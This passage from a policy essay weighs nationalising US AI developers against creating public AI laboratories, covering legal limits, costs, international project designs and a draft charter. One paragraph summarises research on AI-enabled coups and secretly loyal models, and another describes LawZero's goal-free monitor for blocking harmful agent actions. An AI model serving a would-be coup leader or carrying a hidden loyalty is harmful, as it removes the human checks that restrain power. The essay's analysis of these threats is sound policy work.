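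Strict regulation can also count as a taking. Courts consider how much the regulation costs the owner, whether it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and what kind of action the government took. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned overview, suggests that caps on computing power or forced sharing of models could qualify if they destroyed a company's business. Owners rarely win such cases, so takings law limits gradual control much less than it limits seizure.

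A president also needs legal authority to take a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its will. Congress could therefore nationalise an AI developer if it paid the owners, but a president acting alone probably could not.

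The Defense Production Act offers less help than Ackerman hopes. In 1952 it let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. That power ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. A separate law from the period still lets the president take over, with fair compensation, a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind.

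The government still has some power over a company's output under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government can clearly require a company to fill its orders first, but its power to force new contracts on a company is largely untested. Officials would have a fair case for demanding an existing model without the contractual limits on its use, but a weaker case for ordering the company to retrain it. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly let officials demand products that a company doesn't make. Rozenshtein adds that a credible threat may change a company's behaviour, though it did not work on Anthropic in February.

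Even these powers may lapse soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending law, extended them only from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew them for five years. It would also let the government have its orders filled first only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026)).

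### The price of two companies

If Congress bought the companies while they were healthy, it would have to pay roughly what investors think they are worth. The table uses Anthropic's share price on 20 November, OpenAI's valuation in June, and Schneier and Sanders's figure of $200 billion a year for federal research and development.

| Purchase | Price | Years of federal research spending |
|---|---|---|
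| All of Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 7.5 |
| All of OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | 4.3 |
| Both companies | $2.35 trillion | 11.8 |
| Half of both | $1.18 trillion | 5.9 |

The comparison makes a purchase look more expensive than it is, because the government would own something valuable afterwards. If the government borrowed $2.35 trillion at 4%, the interest would be $94 billion a year, a little under half of the research budget, and profits might one day cover that interest. But the government would also take over Anthropic's huge commitments to its suppliers. If it then stopped selling models for safety reasons, taxpayers would have to pay those bills as well as the interest.

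Anthropic is controlled through the founders' single share and the Trust's, so owning half of the company's stock would not give the government control. Congress would have to take both shares. Neither carries a claim on profits, so a court would struggle to price them. At OpenAI, Congress would have to take the Foundation's special shares. Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be private competitors.

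The government also couldn't make the staff stay. Buying Anthropic at market value would pay employees for their shares, and many could then afford to leave. California law does not let employers stop them from joining a rival. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, about half of what Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. Some researchers would stay because they believe in the mission. But if models lose their value within months, as Schneier and Sanders argue, the government would mostly be paying for the team's ability to build the next model.

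### Would a public owner look further ahead?

A public laboratory would not need to earn a return. If it had to give up $10 billion to fix a dangerous model, no shareholder could object, and the sum would equal 5% of federal research spending. The public would also have powers that it lacks over private developers: voters could remove the politicians in charge, Congress could demand documents, and courts could overturn decisions that broke the laboratory's founding law.

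But American voters choose a new House every two years, and people not yet born can't vote. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October, weeks before the midterms, the administration announced $42 million from a national security fund for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $50 million for power lines serving Virginia and West Virginia. At each announcement, cabinet secretaries appeared with a local Republican congressman who faced a serious challenger. Both projects may be worth building, but a laboratory that depended on the same officials could expect pressure to launch a popular model before an election.

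Governments are also more lenient with public bodies than with private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke federal clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be penalised. A federal AI laboratory would also escape some outside checks. California could not easily sue it as the state sued OpenAI, and federal law blocks most damages claims over officials' policy judgements.

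Military rivalry can replace profit as a reason to hurry. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat had concluded that Germany would not, and he left Los Alamos, but the project continued. Under public ownership, the Pentagon would also no longer need a company's consent to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

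### One project instead of several

Developers often cite their rivals as a reason not to slow down, and a merger would remove the American ones. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson accept this benefit but doubt that it is large. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow companies without merging them. A merger would also weaken rivals' reasons to expose each other's failures and publish safety research.

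A government takeover could widen or narrow the US lead over China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its computing power brings the next dangerous capability six months sooner. It would then have a year to pause and test. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try harder to steal the models. A government that had merged its laboratories to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

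Having fewer projects could reduce the risk of an accident even if nobody slowed down. With invented figures, if each of five independent developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If the five developers' risks were independent, a single project could be nearly five times as dangerous as each of them without increasing the total risk. The actual benefit of merging them would be smaller, because developers use similar methods and would probably make many of the same mistakes.

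Forethought nevertheless concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Without competitors, a single project would have no commercial need to share its best models. Fewer outside experts could detect a model secretly loyal to one person. Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a government with that much power could later drop the requirement.

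*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this danger is new. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If obedient AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The head of a private company might try this too, but the government could resist with its own forces and AI. If the president already controlled the army and the only advanced models, nobody would have comparable means to stop him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions. A government laboratory could adopt all these measures, but its leaders would be among the people the measures have to restrain.

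### The five tests under public ownership

| Test | What a good law could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | Safety ranks above revenue and military demand | A later Congress can add other goals |
| Control | A director with a fixed term, confirmed by the Senate | The president may be able to dismiss the director |
| Money | A budget for several years, with no need for sales | Congress can cut it, and the military may offer more |
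| Enforcement | Congress, inspectors and courts can examine decisions | Secrecy, and the limits on suing the government |
| How hard to undo | Only a new law can allow a sale | Congress can pass one, as it did for USEC |

Public ownership helps most with the third test and least with the second, because the country gets a new president at least every eight years, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. In recent years the Supreme Court has also made it easier for presidents to fire the heads of independent agencies, so a fixed term might not protect a director who refused to launch.

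The risk depends heavily on how much the government takes over. If it rescued one bankrupt developer, private rivals could still expose the laboratory's mistakes, and critics of the president could still use other companies' models. Taking over and merging every frontier laboratory would do more to end the race between American developers, but it would remove those checks and leave the public relying on Congress and the courts to restrain the executive branch.

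## Could a new public laboratory do the job?

A public laboratory alongside the private developers would avoid two large problems of a takeover, because Congress would not have to compensate shareholders and the government and the companies could still check each other. Supporters propose three different jobs for it: building the most capable models, doing safety research that companies underfund, and giving researchers and the public access to models and computing power. Providing access can start with a few million dollars a year, while building the most capable models takes tens of billions.

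### Building frontier models together

The best-known proposals for the first job use CERN's name. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a research council that would pool Europe's AI resources as CERN does for physics (The Next Web, 2024). *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed design.

Two other plans are more radical. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory for the whole world and a ban on its rivals. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar favour the model of Intelsat, which sold a service. They consider CERN and the atomic bomb project poor models because they expect people to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly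 for commerce. MacAskill's follow-up for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU countries, their closest neighbours and partners such as Britain and Canada | Any country that signs the treaty | The US and eight allies, then other countries and large companies that invest |
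| Votes | Member countries keep control, with advice from two expert boards | Not specified | In proportion to investment, with 52% for the US |
| Funding | Governments, plus screened private money | Member states, amount not specified | Members buy shares and receive profits |
| Sharing of results | Open where responsible, secret where necessary | Only vetted findings leave the laboratory, and all members share the benefits | Releasing a model takes two-thirds of the votes; countries that stop frontier training get restricted access and some of the profits |
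| Rivals | Carry on | Illegal above a computing limit | Members need approval above a computing limit |

The European plan would create a public frontier developer, but its main aim is to make Europe less dependent on foreign AI, so it would compete in the race without slowing it. It would also be expensive. The Centre for Future Generations estimates in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, roughly ten times what the EU's existing programme provides. At the $60,000 each that analysts suggested in 2024, the chips alone would cost $12 billion. Irgens and Hoos complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission has borrowed CERN's name for much smaller initiatives.

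MAGIC would end the race by law. Member countries would order cloud companies to block any outside training run above a set size and would control exports of advanced chips. The laboratory would first try to build provably safe models as strong as existing ones, and move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Its scientists would work on isolated computers and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

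In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training Ai2's Olmo 3 took about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the ban would now cover a modest model from a charity. They expected to lower the limit over time, as developers learned to do more with less computing power. The plan depends on the ban, but they did not explain how to make it politically possible. Without it, MAGIC would have to compete with other developers while following rules that made it unusually slow.

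MacAskill's proposal gives the United States more reason to join. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the work. Members would agree to get the project's approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice what Epoch AI estimates was used for Grok 4.

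The United States could settle ordinary questions alone with its 52%. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The second condition turns out to be essential. The eight allies would hold 15% of the shares between them, countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and non-members' shares carried no votes either, the American share of the votes would be:

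52 ÷ (52 + 15) ≈ 78%

The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and only the need for six founders would restrain it. But the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds requirement. The 1971 Intelsat treaty dealt with the same problem by capping any one governor's share of the vote at 40%.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States broke its commitments. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, every founder could switch off the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model. He accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks a project without close rivals could pause for months at a critical point. He calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

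### Safety research that companies underfund

The second job is cheaper, because safety researchers often need access to capable models but don't always need to train the largest ones. Companies have too little reason to pay for this work, since a company that develops a new safety technique bears the full cost while its rivals and the public get much of the benefit.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is the largest new attempt to fill the gap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, launched it in June 2025. It had raised more than $35 million by that August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (about US$215 million). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for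 more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada.

LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* explains that it is meant to have no memory or goals of its own, and to act as a check on other models. It would predict whether an AI agent's proposed action was likely to cause harm, so that a developer could block it. A system without goals should have less reason to deceive its users. But LawZero can't make a company install it, and a company in a hurry might reject a monitor that slowed its agents down.

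LawZero chose to be a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". It now expects two governments to provide about six times what it had raised from donors by August 2025. Having two government funders makes it less dependent on either, but both want something in return. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised LawZero for strengthening his country's "sovereign AI capacity", a goal that may not always match what is best for humanity.

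Governments also do some of this work themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, publishes free testing software and had about £66 million a year in 2025. It runs an international research fund with Canada and other partners, which offers grants of up to 1.8 million Canadian dollars, computing power that universities could rarely afford, and private investment in new safety companies (Government of Canada, 2025). The fund's advisers include Bengio and Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. America's equivalent, CAISI, is smaller. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

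### Access to models and computing power

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, data and models that its partners provide. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and had served about 900 research teams and educators by mid-2026, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). One team used it to train a model that recognises agricultural pests.

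In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years to run NAIRR permanently. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* specifies that the award pays for operations and coordination, but not for research or new computers. NAIRR therefore relies on contributions. NSF announced that the company Voltage Park would donate a million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. A cluster of 100,000 processors would use up that donation in ten hours.

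California has planned something similar. A state law of September 2025 calls for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California would host if possible. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

Switzerland has built a public model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages:

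6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about five times the number for Olmo 3 and an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Apertus gives hospitals and schools a model that no company can withdraw. It can't replace a frontier model for difficult work, and its developers can't recall it if someone finds a dangerous use.

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting AI models with the national laboratories' data, supercomputers and experiments. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year, including a simulation of a fusion device and the design of chips that survive radiation.

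Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission. It will also have its own machines, including Solstice, which Argonne National Laboratory plans to equip with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Since a GB200 superchip contains two of these processors, Solstice would be about a quarter of the size the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary to compete in 2026, and many scientific projects would have to share it.

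Genesis depends heavily on the companies that a public laboratory might have to criticise. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies promised tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Companies also outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 project teams. Relying on companies helps scientists get good tools quickly, but it wouldn't suit an institution that had to judge whether those tools were safe.

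### What the budgets could buy

Anthropic's commitments of $70.7 billion for the year after September 2026 come to about $8 million an hour. The table shows how long each public budget would cover them.

| Programme | Money | Time covered | Job it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's operations centre | $7 million a year | 52 minutes | Coordinating access |
| Apertus | About $15 million of computing | 2 hours | Access to a basic public model |
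| AI Security Institute | About $88 million a year | 11 hours | Testing and some safety research |
| LawZero | Up to $215 million in total | 27 hours | Safety research |
| Genesis, company contributions | $2.4 billion in total | 12 days | Access for scientists |
| Genesis, federal commitments | Over $5 billion in total | 26 days | Access for scientists, or safety research if redirected |
| CalCompute | None in its founding law | None | None until funded |

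The Apertus figure assumes about 6 million processor-hours at $2.50 each. The comparison makes LawZero and Genesis look better funded than they are, because their totals will probably be spread over several years. The companies contributing to Genesis also set the value of their own contributions, and computing credits can cost a supplier less than their list price.

None of these budgets could pay for a frontier developer, but several could fund serious safety research. Apertus cost less than Anthropic's spending commitments for a single morning, and it shows that a small country can provide a useful public model.

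### Cost, pay, delay, politics and racing

A public laboratory that matched Anthropic's commitments would use 35% of the $200 billion that Congress spends on research each year. MacAskill would spread the cost among governments and investors, but he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 52% of that is $520 billion. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* would accept private money after rigorous screening, which would help with the cost but bring back some commercial influence. The cheaper option is to leave frontier training to companies and have Congress require them to give the laboratory access to their models.

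The low ceiling on federal pay is a bigger obstacle for a safety laboratory than the total cost of salaries. Five hundred researchers at $600,000 each, including benefits, would cost $300 million a year, but federal pay limits are too low for such salaries, and President Trump plans to freeze most federal pay in 2027. An independent nonprofit can pay more if Congress exempts it from the limits on contractors' pay. It still couldn't match the shares that companies offer, so it would have to recruit people who wanted to publish freely or distrusted the companies. MacAskill also expects some researchers to prefer an international project to one that served a single government.

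Government purchasing is often too slow for a field in which models lose their value within months. Argonne's agreement with Nvidia and Oracle offers one way around this: the companies promised to supply some computing power immediately while they built the new machines. However, this arrangement makes the laboratory dependent on its suppliers. Renting from several companies on short contracts would reduce that dependence but cost more per hour.

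Politics has already affected Genesis. The president's 2027 budget requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology and proposed cutting the Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's basic physics. The House's spending bill instead raised the Office of Science's budget and gave the new office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

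Military goals also compete for attention. Skinner reports that the Defense Department planned to commit more than $1.3 billion to national science and technology challenges in 2027, and Burt lists faster weapons design among the mission's challenges. CERN's founders dealt with such pressure by banning both military work and instructions from governments. LawZero has a weaker protection in that it has two sponsors, and neither can close it by withdrawing alone.

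The last objection is that a public frontier laboratory would add a competitor. Adding a sixth developer to the earlier example, which used invented figures for five, would raise the total risk of a catastrophe from 9.6% to 11.4%. The MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI proposals address this by restricting other developers. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing power. A country acting alone can't impose such a limit, but it can prohibit its own laboratory from building systems more capable than those companies already sell.

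Even a laboratory that stayed behind the frontier could speed up the AI race by accident. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, safer model might also make the largest models much stronger. The laboratory would have to check some safety findings for this risk before publishing them.

### A charter for an American laboratory

The charter below combines these designs in a nonprofit that Congress would create and fund to do the second job and part of the third. It leaves out the first job because one country can't build a frontier laboratory without joining the race.

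1. Purpose. The laboratory works to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, and this ranks above speed, revenue and military advantage. It does no weapons work and sells no models. It may not train a model more capable than those that companies already offer. *Disputed:* supporters of MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI would want it at the frontier. The charter lets it join such a project if a treaty first restricts rivals.

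2. Appointments. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863, elects seven directors for staggered six-year terms and can remove them for misconduct or for abandoning the purpose. Directors and senior staff may not own shares in AI developers or their suppliers. *Disputed:* directors whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed would have more democratic authority, but a president might then be able to dismiss them.

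3. Funding. Congress pays $10 billion at the start, to last five years. Of the $2 billion a year, $1.2 billion goes on computing, $300 million on staff and $500 million on outside researchers. *Disputed:* the charter refuses gifts from AI companies, on which NAIRR and Genesis rely. Congress could charge every developer a fee instead.

4. Publication and security. The laboratory publishes its results unless a review panel finds that they would help an attacker or make models much more powerful. Each decision to withhold lasts a year, and the panel must then renew it or let it lapse. Models on loan from companies stay on isolated machines. *Disputed:* the developers of Apertus release everything, while MAGIC would keep most research secret.

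5. Enforcement. GAO, Congress's audit agency, inspects the laboratory every year, and the attorney general of the state where it is based can sue directors who abandon the purpose. Staff may send safety warnings to Congress, and directors may add comments but not change them. A separate law gives the laboratory access to frontier models before release. *Disputed:* the laboratory can publish a warning but can't stop a launch. A private board probably couldn't hold such a power under the Constitution, so a regulator would have to act on the warning.

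6. Dissolution. The laboratory closes after ten years unless Congress renews it. Its computers and data then pass to public universities or national laboratories, and nobody may sell them to a developer. *Disputed:* a permanent institution could plan further ahead, but Intelsat outlived the problem that governments had created it to solve.

At $2.50 per processor-hour, $1.2 billion a year would buy 480 million processor-hours. That is enough for about 80 training runs the size of Apertus's, or very roughly one the size of Grok 4's, which dates from July 2025. Researchers could run many experiments on medium-sized models, but they would need the companies' cooperation, or a legal right of access, to study the newest models.

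The charter does well on the first of the five tests, legal purpose, because it puts safety above competing goals. On control, scientists choose the directors, not investors or the president. Some of those scientists may hope for grants from the laboratory, so the Academy would need conflict-of-interest rules for its voters. The laboratory's money is safe from companies and annual budget fights for five years. But as the fifth year approached, its managers would have reason to please Congress, perhaps by exaggerating dangers or avoiding criticism of a company that powerful members favoured.

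Enforcement would be stronger than at Anthropic, since a public official could sue and auditors could inspect the work, but secrecy about dangerous findings would still limit what outsiders could check. The arrangement would be only moderately hard to undo, because a later Congress could change the laboratory's purpose or refuse to renew it. Congress could also cancel money the Treasury had not yet paid out, so the charter has it transfer all $10 billion at the start to a fund the laboratory owns.
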